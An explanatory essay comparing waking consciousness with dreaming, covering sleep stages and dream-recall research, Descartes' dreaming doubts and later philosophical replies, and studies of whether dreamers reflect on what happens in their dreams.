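# How waking consciousness differs from dreaming: awareness of the world, self-recognition and sustained thought

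## Sleep, dreams and the three features compared

A dream is an experience during sleep in which a person seems to be present in a scene. The dreamer may walk down a street or argue with a friend in the dream, usually without knowing that they are asleep. Philosophers, and more recently sleep researchers, have asked what a waking person has that a dreamer lacks. The usual answers are awareness of the surrounding world, knowledge of who one is, and the ability to keep up a line of thought. Each answer is partly right, but each covers several abilities, and dreaming does not weaken them all equally.

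While a dream is going on, the dreamer normally takes the scene to be real, though it often seems absurd after waking. Mutz and Javadi (2017) reviewed the research on dreams from REM sleep, the stage that yields the most vivid ones, in *Exploring the neural correlates of dream phenomenology and altered states of consciousness*. They concluded that the dreamer typically has the experience of being awake. But the ordinary dreamer misjudges the source of the experience, taking a scene that comes from their own brain for the outside world.

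### A night's sleep and how researchers measure it

StatPearls' *EEG Normal Sleep* (2026), a clinical reference article, defines sleep as a reversible state of reduced awareness with distinct patterns of brain waves. REM sleep is named for its rapid eye movements. During REM sleep, the muscles go slack and the brain waves resemble those of waking. All other sleep is NREM sleep, which has three stages: N1 (the drift into sleep), N2 (light sleep) and N3 (deep or slow-wave sleep, which older papers split into stages 3 and 4).

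A healthy sleeper moves roughly from N1 through N2 to N3, then into REM sleep, before the cycle repeats. Cajochen, Reichert and colleagues (2023), in *Ultradian sleep cycles*, analysed 6,064 of these cycles from 369 healthy people who had eight hours in bed in a Basel laboratory. The median cycle lasted 96 minutes, and most nights held three or four complete cycles. A typical REM episode lasted 11 minutes in one person and 41 in another. *A Review of Sleep and Its Disorders in Patients with Parkinson's Disease* describes how slow-wave sleep dominates the first half of the night and REM episodes lengthen as the night goes on. *REM-OSA as a Tool to Understand Both the Architecture of Sleep* estimates that NREM sleep makes up about three quarters of total sleep.

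Researchers tell the stages apart by simultaneously recording brain waves from electrodes on the scalp (the electroencephalogram, or EEG), eye movements from electrodes beside the eyes, and muscle tone, usually from the chin. A scorer then labels the recording in short stretches, commonly of 30 seconds. These labels are judgements, and scorers don't always agree. In *A dream EEG and mentation database*, Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic scorer over six sets of recordings. It matched the human labels a little over 72% of the time, about as often as human scorers match one another.

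The same database shows how often people recall something when experimenters wake them from each stage. Its first release pooled 2,643 awakenings from 20 datasets, and 1,550 of them could be compared by stage. Stucky (2025), in *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, averaged the recall rates from 69 awakening studies published between 2000 and 2024. The last two columns of the table below give both sets of results.

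| Stage | Brain waves | Eyes | Muscle tone | Recall, database | Recall, 69 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking | Fast and low; 8–12 Hz when relaxed with eyes closed | Active | High | – | – |
| N1 | Slowing towards 4–7 Hz | Slow rolling | Reduced | 88% | 84.9% |
| N2 | Brief 12–16 Hz bursts (spindles) and large single waves (K-complexes) | Still | Lower | 56% | 53.2% |
| N3 | Trains of large, slow waves, 0.5–4 Hz | Still | Minimal | 48% | 50.8% |
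| REM | Low and fairly fast, close to waking | Rapid movements | Almost none | 81% | 83.4% |

The two columns agree closely, but they draw on some of the same studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The database figure for N3 also comes from only 64 awakenings.

An early and influential study found dreams after 80% of awakenings from REM sleep but only 7% from NREM sleep, and many people still believe that dreams occur only in REM sleep. By 2000, the psychologist Tore Nielsen's review of earlier work put the averages at 81.9% for REM and 43% for NREM, figures that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) still cites. One proposed explanation for the higher NREM figure is that the question changed. In the 1960s, David Foulkes began asking sleepers what had been going through their minds, where others had asked what they were dreaming, and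 so he recorded plainer experiences. However, Stucky found no significant difference between the two questions in the newer studies.

The way people are woken seems to matter for dream recall. Recall was about ten percentage points higher when sleepers were called by name than when an alarm woke them, and about fourteen points higher at home than in a laboratory. Because people report dreams after waking, a sleeper who reports nothing may have forgotten a dream. Some people are sure that they experienced something but cannot say what, which researchers call a white dream.

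Wong and colleagues also count any recalled experience as a dream, even a single thought or image, so their rates overstate how often a sleeper was in a scene. In *Structural differences between REM and non-REM dream reports assessed by graph analysis*, which collected reports from 20 people, about 75% of REM reports described an elaborate sequence of events, against 44% of N2 reports. Isolated images made up 15% of the REM reports and 43% of the N2 reports. Late in the night, however, NREM reports can be indistinguishable from REM reports.

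### Dividing the three features

Awareness of the world has three components. *Sensory connection* is the effect that outside stimuli have on experience and behaviour. It falls sharply in sleep, a change called sensory disconnection. The *sense of reality* is the impression that what one experiences is really there. *State awareness* is knowing correctly whether one is awake or dreaming. These components can change separately, even when a sleeper is not dreaming. Boulakis, Demertzi and colleagues point out in *Spontaneous thoughts and experiences across wakefulness and sleep* that people often fail to notice that they have fallen asleep, and that some sleepers, especially those with insomnia, feel awake while their recordings show clear signs of sleep.

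Philosophers disagree about how closely the sense of reality in dreams matches that of waking life. Some compare dreaming to being absorbed in a novel or a film. Michael Barkasi argues that a dreamer feels immersed in a scene but lacks the kind of presence that comes from using vision to guide real movement. Neither view implies that dreamers usually recognize that the scene is unreal.

Self-recognition can also be divided into three components. The *minimal self* is the bare sense of being someone located somewhere. The philosopher Jennifer Windt argues from dreams that a person can have it without even the sense of owning a body. The *autobiographical self* is oneself as known through memories, name, history and plans. The third component is *recognising one's thoughts and acts as one's own*, rather than experiencing them as merely happening or coming from somebody else. In some dreams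 the sleeper dreams of being a different person, so the minimal self remains but the autobiographical self changes.

Dreamers have thoughts, but sustained thought also requires holding a goal in mind over time, reasoning towards it, and checking the results for mistakes. Checking is a form of metacognition, the awareness and assessment of one's own thoughts and mental state. Mutz and Javadi found less metacognition and reflection in REM dreams, along with poor access to the past and the expected future. Some dreamers still puzzle over impossible events or weigh alternatives before a decision, so reasoning is possible in dreams.

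### One dream, component by component

Here is an invented report of the kind that a sleeper might give on waking:

> I was in my grandmother's kitchen, but it was also the departure hall of an airport. I had to find my passport before they called the flight. I thought it would be with the other papers, so I went through the drawers, and they were full of wet leaves, which seemed normal. My grandmother told me to hurry up. A phone kept ringing and I couldn't find that either. Then I was packing shoes for a school trip. I woke up and my alarm was going off. My grandmother died ten years ago, and I left school long before that.

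| Component | In this dream | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory connection | Weakened | The alarm probably got through, but as a ringing phone |
| Sense of reality | Present | The dreamer hurries and searches as if the flight mattered |
| State awareness | Absent | The thought of being asleep never arises |
| Minimal self | Present | Someone stands in a kitchen and looks into drawers |
| Autobiographical self | Weakened | The dreamer knows the grandmother but has lost her death and their own age |
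| Thoughts and acts as one's own | Weakened | The search feels like the dreamer's doing; the grandmother's words do not |
| Holding a goal | Weakened | The passport drives several steps, then gives way to shoes |
| Reasoning | Weakened | Looking among the papers is sensible, but the dreamer draws nothing from the leaves |
| Checking | Absent | Neither the leaves nor the double location raises a doubt |

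Some of these marks are less certain than others. The dreamer's hurry suggests that the kitchen seemed real, but nobody asked. The grandmother's words are also an odd case, because the sleeper's brain produced both sides of the conversation but only one side seemed to be the sleeper's own. The dreamer attributed her words to another person, which would be correct when a relative speaks in waking life but was wrong here. This is a smaller example of the same error about source.

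The marks also show why bizarreness is a poor test of dreaming. If the dream had no leaves or airport, and the dreamer were searching an ordinary kitchen for a passport, the report would sound like waking life. But the dreamer would be no more aware of where the kitchen came from.

### Lucid dreams and wandering minds

If the dreamer had looked at the wet leaves and thought, "This is a dream," the dream would have been a *lucid dream*, one in which the dreamer knows that they are dreaming. Checking and state awareness would have gone from absent to present. Sensory connection need not have changed, and the kitchen might have looked as solid as before. Some lucid dreamers can alter the scene at will, while others only know that they are dreaming. Lucidity ranges from a passing suspicion to deliberate steering of the story, and it is rare in people who have not trained for it. The Dutch writer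 Frederik van Eeden coined the term in 1913, although Aristotle had already remarked that a sleeper can be aware of dreaming.

A *false awakening* is almost the reverse. The dreamer seems to wake up, and perhaps to get dressed, while still asleep. They have a definite but false belief about their own state, which is why the definition of state awareness includes the word "correctly".

Waking consciousness also varies. People drift from a task into memories, plans and fantasies, and they spend a large part of waking life in this mind wandering. According to Boulakis and colleagues, people who are interrupted during studies and asked what they are thinking report a blank mind about 10–15% of the time. Someone who reaches the bottom of a page without taking in a word has lost track of the goal, failed to check whether they were following the text, and for a while lost awareness of their surroundings.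 The philosopher Thomas Metzinger treats both mind wandering and dreaming as a recurring loss of deliberate control over one's thoughts. Manuela Kirberg adds that bizarre shifts, supposedly distinctive of dreams, are also frequent in mind wandering.

It would therefore be unfair to compare the average dream with a waking person at their most alert, solving a problem or answering an experimenter, because some of the contrast would come from the alertness. A daydreamer on a train makes a better comparison. Their thoughts may be as loosely connected as a dreamer's, but they can normally tell the daydream from the real train around them, and a question from another passenger will usually bring their attention back to their surroundings.

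### What each kind of evidence can reach

No one method covers all nine components. Philosophers can work out what it would take to tell waking from dreaming, but not how often dreamers manage it. Dream reports provide evidence about the self and the course of thought, but they depend on memory, and how far to trust them is disputed. Experimenters can play sounds to a sleeper and measure the response, which tests sensory connection without any report. Lucid dreamers can answer from inside the dream with eye movements agreed beforehand, but they have the state awareness that ordinary dreamers lack, so their answers may not apply to ordinary dreams. Brain recordings cover the whole night, but researchers still need reports to interpret them. The best classifiers that Wong and colleagues trained on EEG separated awakenings with and without a recalled experience at 0.70 in REM sleep and 0.59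 in NREM sleep, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Waking experiments and clinical cases show which abilities can fail on their own, though a likeness to dreaming does not prove a common cause. Theories connect these findings and predict new ones, but they depend on the same data. All of this work is limited because experimenters can rarely question an ordinary dreamer without waking them, so almost all testimony about ordinary dreams comes from people who are no longer dreaming.

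## Whether a person can tell from within that they are awake

People who are awake normally assume they are awake, and so do most dreamers. The waking person is right but could be right by luck, and state awareness means knowing that one is awake or dreaming. Philosophers have therefore asked what evidence a waking person has that a dreamer lacks. This evidence has to be available from within. Asking a sleep researcher to check the EEG would not help, because a person can dream that too.

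### Descartes' two doubts

René Descartes gave the problem its best-known form in his *Meditations* (1641), where he looked for beliefs that he could not doubt. He first considered the senses, which sometimes mislead people about the size of things, though a closer look usually corrects the mistake. Dreams worried him more, because they had often convinced him that he was sitting by the fire in his dressing gown when he was lying undressed in bed. He objected that his eyes were now wide open and that he was stretching out his hand deliberately, which would not feel so distinct in sleep. Then he remembered that similar thoughts had tricked him in dreams.

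The worry that one might be dreaming is older than Descartes. Ichikawa's *Cartesian Epistemology without Cartesian Dreams* quotes a version that the theologian al-Ghazali wrote around 1100, and Thomas Hobbes complained in 1641 that Descartes's argument was unoriginal. But writers before Descartes had mostly mentioned dreams in passing, alongside other errors of the senses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the Descartes scholar Lex Newman, distinguishes two doubts in the text. The *now-dreaming doubt* concerns the present moment. Put in the first person, as Descartes wrote, it runs roughly as follows:

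1. I have dreamt of ordinary scenes and been convinced, while the dream lasted, that I was awake.
2. Nothing in my present experience marks it off from such a dream.
3. So I cannot rule out that I am dreaming now.
4. Unless I can rule that out, I do not know that the things I seem to see and touch are there.
5. So my senses do not now give me knowledge of the world around me.

The *always-dreaming doubt* extends to the whole of a life:

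1. The experiences that I count as waking are similar to the ones that I count as dreams.
2. My dreams came from my own mind, and the things in them were not there.
3. Nothing in the experiences that I count as waking shows that they came about in any other way.
4. So, for all I know, I have never been awake, and everything I believe through my senses may be false.

Someone troubled only by the now-dreaming doubt can accept that they have often been awake and have learned a good deal about the world, but they cannot tell whether they are awake now. Under the always-dreaming doubt, they cannot assume they have ever been awake, which also makes this doubt harder to state. Descartes found out that dreams deceive by waking up from them, and if he has never woken up, he cannot rely on that discovery. A sceptic can reply that they assume the ordinary view of dreams only to show that this view undermines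 itself.

Both doubts apply only to beliefs that come from the senses. Descartes thought that two and three make five even in a dream, so to question arithmetic he had to suppose that an evil genius was deceiving him.

Much of the later debate concerns the claim that nothing distinguishes waking experience from a dream. This could mean that a dream seems like waking life even in retrospect, which fits the fireside scene, or only that it seems so while it lasts. The dream of the grandmother's kitchen fits the weaker reading, because the wet leaves in the drawers seemed normal at the time and absurd afterwards.

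John Locke thought dreams could not copy pain like that of being burned, and he invited doubters to compare dreaming of being in a fire with actually being in one. However, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming*, studies of dream diaries and lucid dreamers have found sharp, localised pain in dreams, though rarely. Locke could still say that nobody dreams the prolonged agony of burning, but then only people in agony could be certain they were awake.

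### The coherence test

Towards the end of the *Meditations*, Descartes offers a way to tell waking from dreaming. He observes that dreams seldom connect with the rest of a person's life and that people in them appear and vanish without explanation. A person should therefore ask where a thing came from, where it is now and when it appeared, and whether they can link it without a break to everything else they remember. Someone who finds a visitor in their kitchen, for example, might recall the doorbell, the walk to the front door and the phone call that arranged the visit. If they can make these links, Descartes says, they are awake.

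Hobbes objected that a person might dream of making these links, and the kitchen dream shows how that could happen. If the dreamer had asked whether the scene fitted their life, they would have compared it with a life in which their grandmother was alive and a school trip was coming up. The scene might well have seemed to fit, because the dream had altered both the scene and the memories they would have used to check it.

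Another critic, Pierre Bourdin, challenged Descartes' more general rule that whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly is true. Bourdin argued that an idea in a dream may seem clear and distinct when it is not. The coherence test has the same problem, because the person has to judge whether the links hold, and dreaming may impair that judgement.

People do have dreams of this kind. In *Dreams vs. Argumentum ad Lapidem*, Tomasik describes three dreams of his own in which he was convinced that he was not dreaming. One person's anecdotes don't show how common such dreams are, but Hobbes needed only to show that they are possible.

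So the coherence test cannot give Descartes the certainty he wanted. It may still be useful in practice if dreamers who try it fail more often than waking people do. Even then, failure would not prove that someone is asleep, because a traveller who wakes in a dark hotel room may briefly be unable to say how they got there.

### Does the dreamer's mistake affect the waking person?

Hobbes thought that waking people had some way to tell that they were awake. In *Leviathan* (1651) he held that they can recognise the absurdity of dreams, which dreamers are too absorbed to notice. The twentieth-century philosopher Bernard Williams argued more generally from this asymmetry that dreamers' inability to tell that they are dreaming does not show that waking people cannot tell that they are awake.

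Ichikawa argues that a person may be able to distinguish waking from dreaming while awake, yet lose that ability while dreaming. The sceptic overlooks this in reasoning that, because dreamers can mistake their state for waking, nobody can distinguish the two, and so people who are awake cannot know that they are not dreaming. Similarly, someone who is very drunk may be unable to tell that they have drunk too much, yet when sober they can easily tell that they have not. In an example Ichikawa takes from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, a person killed by a truck this morning cannot work out that they are dead, but a living reader can rule out having died this morning.

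Jennifer Windt does not think this removes the worry. Some dreamers conclude that they are awake through confused reasoning that seems sound to them. She argues that if this can happen, however rarely, nobody can ever be sure that their present reasoning is sound. Ichikawa replies that she is assuming a person's evidence consists only of how things feel to them. Many philosophers, called externalists, reject this assumption. They hold that someone who sees that a plane has landed has better evidence than someone who merely seems to see it, even if both feel equally sure. A waking person who sees the room around them would then have evidence that no dreamer has.

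The asymmetry reply blocks the sceptic's inference, but it does not show that waking people can tell they are awake. The comparison with drunkenness is persuasive because everyone already agrees that sober people can tell they are sober, whereas the sceptic disputes the equivalent claim about waking people. A full answer should therefore identify something that waking people can do and dreamers cannot.

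### Critical reflection as a sign of being awake

Thomas Grundmann proposed such an ability in 2002, arguing that a person who looks inward and notices that they can reflect critically has good reason to think they are awake. His proposal relies on dream research and fits Mutz and Javadi's finding that reflection is weaker in REM dreams. It also has an advantage over the coherence test, because the person only needs to notice what their mind is doing now and does not need to trust their memories of the past week.

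Lucid dreams are a counterexample to treating critical reflection as a sign of being awake, because some dreamers work out that they are asleep by reflecting critically. In practice, the criterion seldom misleads lucid dreamers because they already know they are asleep. The harder case is a dreamer who considers the question, feels that they have thought it through and decides that they are awake. Bourdin's objection applies here as well, since a person can feel that they have reflected critically without having done so.

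Grundmann claimed only that reflection gives a person good reason to believe they are awake, which allows for occasional failure. The strength of that reason depends on how often ordinary dreamers reflect, or think they do. It may also vary from person to person. People with narcolepsy, for instance, sometimes believe for days that something they dreamed really happened.

### Whether dreamers hallucinate or imagine

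These replies leave open what kind of experience a dream is. Most philosophers now accept that dreams are experiences, though Norman Malcolm and Daniel Dennett doubted it. Windt, Bucci and Millière (2017), in *Relocating dreams on the conceptual map*, describe the narrower questions that have replaced that debate. Two bear directly on scepticism: whether dreamers hallucinate or only imagine, and whether they really hold false beliefs.

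On the standard view, dreamers hallucinate. Someone who dreams of leaves in a kitchen has an experience like seeing leaves, although none are there. Macpherson (2024) argues in *Perception in Dreams* that dreams can also contain real perception. A sleeper who hears an alarm clock as a ringing phone might be an example. This complicates the standard view but does little to answer the sceptic, because the sleeper is still wrong about what they are hearing.

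The rival view is that dreaming resembles daydreaming but is more absorbing. It makes two separable claims. The first is that dream scenes consist of mental images, like those people form when they picture an absent friend. The second is that dreamers imagine what happens in the dream without believing it, so someone who dreams that a flight is about to leave does not believe that it is. Colin McGinn accepts the first claim but thinks that dreamers have real beliefs. Sosa's answer to the sceptic rests on the second claim, and Ichikawa has defended both.

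People can usually choose what to imagine, but dreams seem to happen to them, which looks like a reason to reject the claim about images. Ichikawa replied in 2009 that some lucid dreamers steer their dreams. He took this to show that dreams in general are subject to the will, even when the dreamer is not deliberately controlling them.

Evidence from aphantasia, an often lifelong inability to form mental images at will, counts against that answer. Many people with aphantasia still dream, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Cecily Whiteley argued in 2021 that dreamers therefore cannot actively produce dream imagery in the way Ichikawa suggested. Her argument still allows dreams to be passive imaginings, since many people with aphantasia also have involuntary images while awake.

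*The Phenomenology of Offline Perception* compared dream imagery with voluntary imagery across several senses in 226 people. If one mechanism produced both, people with vivid voluntary images should also tend to have vivid dream images. But correlations within each state were significantly larger than correlations between the two, and the researchers took this as evidence for two distinct networks. The link between the two kinds of vividness also varied with how often people recalled dreams and had lucid dreams. These results suggest that dreaming is not just picturing things with one's eyes closed, though they don't show that it is hallucination. Comparing dreams with spontaneous daydreams would more fairly test the view that dreaming is a form of imagination.

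Other evidence is mixed. In lucid dreams the eyes follow objects smoothly, as they do in perception but not in imagination. However, dream scenes can lack the rich colour and background detail of scenes people see when awake. Windt concludes that dreaming is a distinct kind of experience, while Melanie Rosen allows that some dreams, or parts of them, are hallucinations and others are imaginings. A mixed view of this kind seems the safest on present evidence.

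### A test based on imagination

If dream scenes do consist of images, there may be a simple way to find out whether one is awake. In *Imagining a Way Out of Dream Skepticism*, Gregory (2023) starts from the premise that a person cannot have two separate images in the same sense at the same time. Someone looking at their office can picture a forest and still see the desk, but someone who is only picturing their office would have to replace it with the forest or merge the two into one scene.

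A person who seems to see an office can therefore test whether they are perceiving it by trying to picture a forest. If they can do so while the office stays in view, the office cannot be an image, so they must be perceiving it. The same test works for hearing if they try to imagine a tune while they seem to hear traffic.

The test works only if dream scenes are images. If the dreamer is hallucinating the office rather than imagining it, the limit on having two images at once does not apply, and the dreamer could pass. The findings of *The Phenomenology of Offline Perception* raise another difficulty. If separate networks produce dream images and voluntary images, the limit on having two voluntary images at once may not apply to having one of each kind.

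Hobbes's objection also applies here. A dreamer's office might turn into a forest and then back again, and the dreamer might remember both as having been there together. People with aphantasia cannot use the visual version of the test, because they cannot picture a forest on request and would fail even when awake.

The test still has some value. Researchers could ask trained lucid dreamers to try it and report what happened, which would at least show whether sleepers can pass. But lucid dreamers already know that they are dreaming, so their results might not hold for someone who believes the dream is real.

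### Whether dreamers believe what they dream

Sosa answers the sceptic without relying on a test for being awake. He points out that what happens *in* a dream need not happen *while* a person dreams. Someone chased by a lion in a dream is not running from a lion at that moment. Similarly, he argues, someone who believes in a dream that they are awake does not hold that belief while they sleep, but only imagines holding it.

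If that is right, nobody can falsely believe that they are awake. A person who asks whether they are awake can believe that they are, disbelieve it or suspend judgement, and only believing it guarantees that they will be right. Hamdo (2025) explains in *Imagination and belief in dreams* that Sosa therefore puts "I think, therefore I am awake" on a level with Descartes' "I think, therefore I am".

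Beliefs normally respond to perception and lead to action, and people revise them when they conflict with other beliefs. Ichikawa argued in 2009 that dream beliefs do none of this, and the case for denying that dreamers have beliefs rests on this difference. Someone who dreams that their flight is leaving does not get out of bed to look for a passport, and nobody watching them could tell what they thought. On waking, they drop the idea without weighing evidence against it.

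A healthy sleeper's stillness cannot settle whether they believe what they dream, because muscles are slack in REM sleep and the sleeper could have a real belief but be unable to act on it. Patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder lose this slackness, and they may run or fight in ways that match the dreams they later report. This does not prove that they believe in their attackers, since someone absorbed in imagining might also lash out.

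Lucid dreams are again a problem for a sweeping version of the claim. A lucid dreamer seems really to believe, correctly, that they are dreaming. If sleepers can have that belief, Sosa needs to explain why they cannot believe that they are awake.

In 2008 Ichikawa held that ordinary dreamers only imagine that they are awake, but he thought that the sceptic's doubt remained. A dreamer who mistakes an imagined belief for a real one is deceived about their own mind, even if they have no false belief about their surroundings. So a waking person can be sure that they are awake if they really believe it, but they have to know that they believe it and are not just imagining that they do.

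Hamdo develops a similar objection. He thinks that dreams consist mainly of vivid images that arise involuntarily, and that these can produce the feeling of believing without any belief. That feeling is, in his view, enough to sustain dream scepticism, though he accepts that the result is not scepticism about knowledge in Sosa's technical sense. This concedes a lot, because Descartes' conclusion was about knowledge, and a person can feel uneasy about a belief they are entitled to hold.

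Ichikawa has since moved closer to Sosa. He now stresses that Sosa's evidence for being awake is the belief itself, not the impression of having one. A dreamer who has only the impression lacks that evidence, just as someone who only seems to see a plane land lacks the evidence of someone who sees it. The argument about belief therefore leads to the same dispute between Windt and the externalists as the asymmetry reply. Those who limit evidence to how things feel will probably find Sosa's answer empty, while externalists can accept it if his account of dream belief is correct.

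### What an imperfect check is worth

None of these checks gives certainty, but their results can still be evidence. How much a result adds depends on how likely the person already was to be awake, and on how often people pass the check when awake and when dreaming.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a person is ten times as likely to be awake as dreaming on occasions when they run the check. They pass it 99% of the time when awake and 30% of the time in dreams. Passing multiplies the odds by 0.99 divided by 0.30, which is 3.3, so odds of 10 to 1 become 33 to 1. Counting 1,100 such occasions gives the same result:

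| Result | Awake | Dreaming | Odds, awake to dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occasions | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| Check passed | 990 | 30 | 33 to 1 |
| Check failed | 10 | 70 | 1 to 7 |

Passing the check raises the probability of being awake from about 91% to about 97%. Failing it changes the probability far more. Because waking people hardly ever fail, a person who does is seven times as likely to be dreaming as awake. So a check that dreamers sometimes pass can still be useful for discovering a dream.

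Passing the check a second time probably raises the odds of being awake by less than the first pass did, because whatever let a dreamer pass once, such as a false memory of the past week, is likely to still be there a minute later. The second pass would raise the odds to about 109 to 1 if the two results were independent. If dreamers always passed as often as waking people did, the multiplier would be 1 and the odds would stay at 10 to 1 however often the person repeated the check.

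A sceptic will reject the calculation at its first step, the prior odds of 10 to 1. Those odds would have to come from facts about how long people sleep and how much of that time they dream. People learn such facts from clocks, laboratories and their own memories of mornings, all of which depend on the senses. Under the now-dreaming doubt, a person cannot tell which of those memories come from waking life. Under the always-dreaming doubt, there may be no waking occasions to count. The pass rates of 99% and 30% are open to the same objection. The sceptic only has to claim that nobody is entitled to put a number on the chance of dreaming, not that dreaming is likely.

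No reply will satisfy a sceptic who refuses every premise drawn from experience. Ichikawa argues that this supports scepticism less than it appears to, because the same demand would undermine logic. Nobody can show that Q follows from P and "if P then Q" without using that same kind of reasoning, yet few people conclude that they do not know it. In his view, a person can know something without being able to prove it to someone who rejects all their evidence. A person who accepts this may use what they know about sleep to estimate the odds that they are awake, and use those odds as a baseline for judging how much a particular check adds.

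## What dream reports show about thinking in dreams

The strength of Grundmann's appeal to critical reflection depends on how rarely ordinary dreamers reflect. Nearly everything researchers know about this comes from what people say after they wake. One group of researchers concludes from such reports that dreamers hardly think about what is happening to them. Another draws the seemingly opposite conclusion that dreamers do so almost as much as waking people.

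### Whether reports are evidence of experience

Norman Malcolm denied in the 1950s that dreams are experiences. He argued that anyone who is conscious in any way is by definition not sound asleep, so nobody can have experiences in sound sleep. On his view, someone who says "I dreamt that I was frightened" is not reporting fear felt in the night, just as someone who dreamt of climbing a mountain is not reporting a climb. Malcolm considered the waking report the only criterion of dreaming, and he thought that scientists who treated REM sleep as a sign of dreaming had changed the meaning of the word.

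Thomas Nagel replied that Malcolm had at most shown something about how people use the word "experience", not about what goes on in a sleeper's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics objected that science does not need a single strict criterion. Researchers can accept the explanation that is simplest, most plausible and best at predicting new findings, using brain recordings and behaviour as well as reports.

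Daniel Dennett raised a harder problem in 1976. He imagined that the brain inserts a dream into memory at the moment of waking, like a prerecorded cassette. The person would then remember an experience they never had. Whoever reported the dream of the grandmother's kitchen, for example, would remember searching the drawers but would not have searched them, even in a dream. People would give the same reports whether or not this theory was true, so Dennett concluded that reports could not show whether it was.

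In 1861, the French scholar Alfred Maury described a long dream about the French Revolution that ended with his execution at the guillotine. He woke to find that the headboard had fallen on his neck. The dream seemed to lead up to a blow he could not have foreseen, which suggested to him that the whole dream had arisen as he woke.

The best evidence against the cassette theory comes from people who act during their dreams. Lucid dreamers have made eye movements agreed in advance during REM sleep and, after waking, described making them. Patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder move in ways that often match the dreams they later report. At least some dreams therefore occur during sleep. The theory could still be true of ordinary dreams in healthy people, but its defenders would have to explain why those dreams arise so differently. Brain recordings alone would not refute this version of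 the theory, because the brain would presumably also be active while preparing a dream that the sleeper did not experience.

Even if dreams are experiences, reports of them may be inaccurate. Melanie Rosen argued in 2013 that people partly fabricate their dream reports, turning what they remember into a more orderly story. This could make thinking in dreams look better or worse than it was. A waking person might supply a sensible reason for something they did in the dream for no reason, or forget a brief doubt. Scientific opinion on whether people dream in colour or in black and white has also shifted over time, which Eric Schwitzgebel takes to show that people can be badly wrong about their own dreams.

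Jennifer Windt defends dream reports collected under good conditions, especially when experimenters wake a sleeper at a chosen moment and immediately ask for a report. The sleeper then has little time to forget or embellish the dream, and the experimenters can compare the report with a recording of the preceding sleep. But the sleeper must still remember the dream, and Horton (2023) stresses that every measure of dreaming relies on memory.

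Dream reports are probably better evidence of what a dream included than of what it lacked. If a woman woken from REM sleep says she was searching a kitchen, there is little reason to question that she dreamt of one. If she doesn't mention having any doubts during the dream, she may have had none, or she may have forgotten them or thought them not worth mentioning.

### How researchers collect and score reports

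Waking people in a laboratory lets researchers control the timing and sleep stage, but it is expensive and participants have to sleep in an unfamiliar room. Dream diaries are cheaper and can cover weeks, though people choose what to write down. Some researchers ask people for the most recent dream they can remember. This can capture rare kinds of dream but may favour memorable ones. According to Domhoff (2007), dreams that the same people report in the laboratory and at home differ only slightly. This finding reduces concern about the effect of where people sleep more than concern about how they select and describe their dreams.

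Wong and colleagues assembled the largest recent resource, a collection of awakenings called the DREAM database. It classifies awakenings by whether people recalled an experience, not by whether they reasoned or questioned anything in it, so studies of thinking in dreams still depend on much smaller samples.

Researchers can measure thinking in dreams by having judges score written reports or by having the dreamers answer questions. The psychologists Tracey Kahan and Stephen LaBerge compared the two methods in *Cognition and metacognition in dreaming and waking* (1996). They had 43 students describe one dream and one waking experience and then answer a questionnaire about each. Independent judges rated the same descriptions. For both dreams and waking experiences, the judges found fewer instances of some kinds of thinking than the students reported.

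Neither method is clearly more accurate. People leave much of their thinking out of a story about what happened, so judges will miss some of it. But a direct question may also prompt someone to remember a thought they never had. The choice of method affected how much thinking was found more than it affected how dreams compared with waking. Both students and judges found no difference between dreams and waking in self-reflection, focused attention or commenting to oneself, and both found that people made choices more often when awake.

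Kahan and Sullivan (2012), in *Assessing metacognitive skills in waking and sleep*, tested a later version of this questionnaire on 184 students. Each student set an alarm for half an hour before their usual waking time, wrote down roughly the last 15 minutes of their dream, and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, giving an example for every "yes". On other days an alarm went off while they were awake, and they did the same for the previous 15 minutes. Every student reported two dreams and two waking experiences.

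Half of the students answered the questions again about ten minutes later, and their total scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.90 on average. This shows that people answer consistently, but they could misremember in the same way both times. Kahan and Sullivan accepted only students who recalled dreams on at least two mornings a week, and such people may be more reflective than average. The study tested the questionnaire and did not compare dreaming with waking.

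### Evidence that dreamers think less

In 1978 the sleep researcher Allan Rechtschaffen called dreams "single-minded". People who are awake can listen to a friend while noticing their own boredom and wondering what to have for dinner. Rechtschaffen thought that dreamers usually follow a single train of thoughts and images, and so seldom step back to consider what they are doing. On this view, the woman in the kitchen overlooks the wet leaves because she has no other thoughts alongside her search in which she could wonder about them, not because she reasons badly.

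In *Brain-Mind States*, Fosse, Stickgold and Hobson (2001) collected reports from people at home while a monitor tracked whether they were awake or asleep. They measured how often the reports included thoughts and how often they included hallucinations, such as seeing or hearing things that were not there. Thoughts became gradually less common from waking through sleep onset and NREM sleep to REM sleep, while hallucinations rose sharply. Reports with several hallucinations also became more frequent towards REM sleep, but reports with several thoughts did not.

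Allan Hobson, a Harvard psychiatrist, had long argued that dreaming differs markedly from waking because the brain is in a different chemical state, and he called dreaming a psychosis, though a healthy one. With Edward Pace-Schott and Robert Stickgold, he reviewed earlier research in *Dreaming and the brain* (2000) and found clear differences in degree between the mental activity people report from REM sleep and from waking.

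A lower count of thoughts does not necessarily mean less reasoning. Domhoff and Fox (2015), in *Dreaming and the default network*, describe dreaming as a kind of imagining that people act out more fully than waking thought. Someone awake who worries about a lost passport may think, "It could be in the drawer." A dreamer with the same worry may find herself opening the drawer. Her report would then contain an action where the waking person's report contained a thought, even if both had made the same inference.

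### Evidence that dreamers reflect

Kahan, LaBerge and colleagues (1997) reached a different conclusion in *Similarities and differences between dreaming and waking cognition*. They asked 38 practised dreamers and 50 novices about particular mental activities in recent dreams and waking experiences. Every activity on the questionnaire was reasonably common in both states. People paid attention, commented to themselves and worried about how they appeared to others at similar rates in dreams and in waking life. The novices' results broadly matched those of the practised dreamers, so high-level thinking in dreams was not confined to people with unusual training.

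Dreaming and waking still differed in choice, emotion and reflection on events. The students in the 1996 study had shown no difference in emotion or self-reflection, so those two findings are not consistent across studies. The lower rate of choice in dreams in 1996 may be stronger evidence, because judges and dreamers agreed on it.

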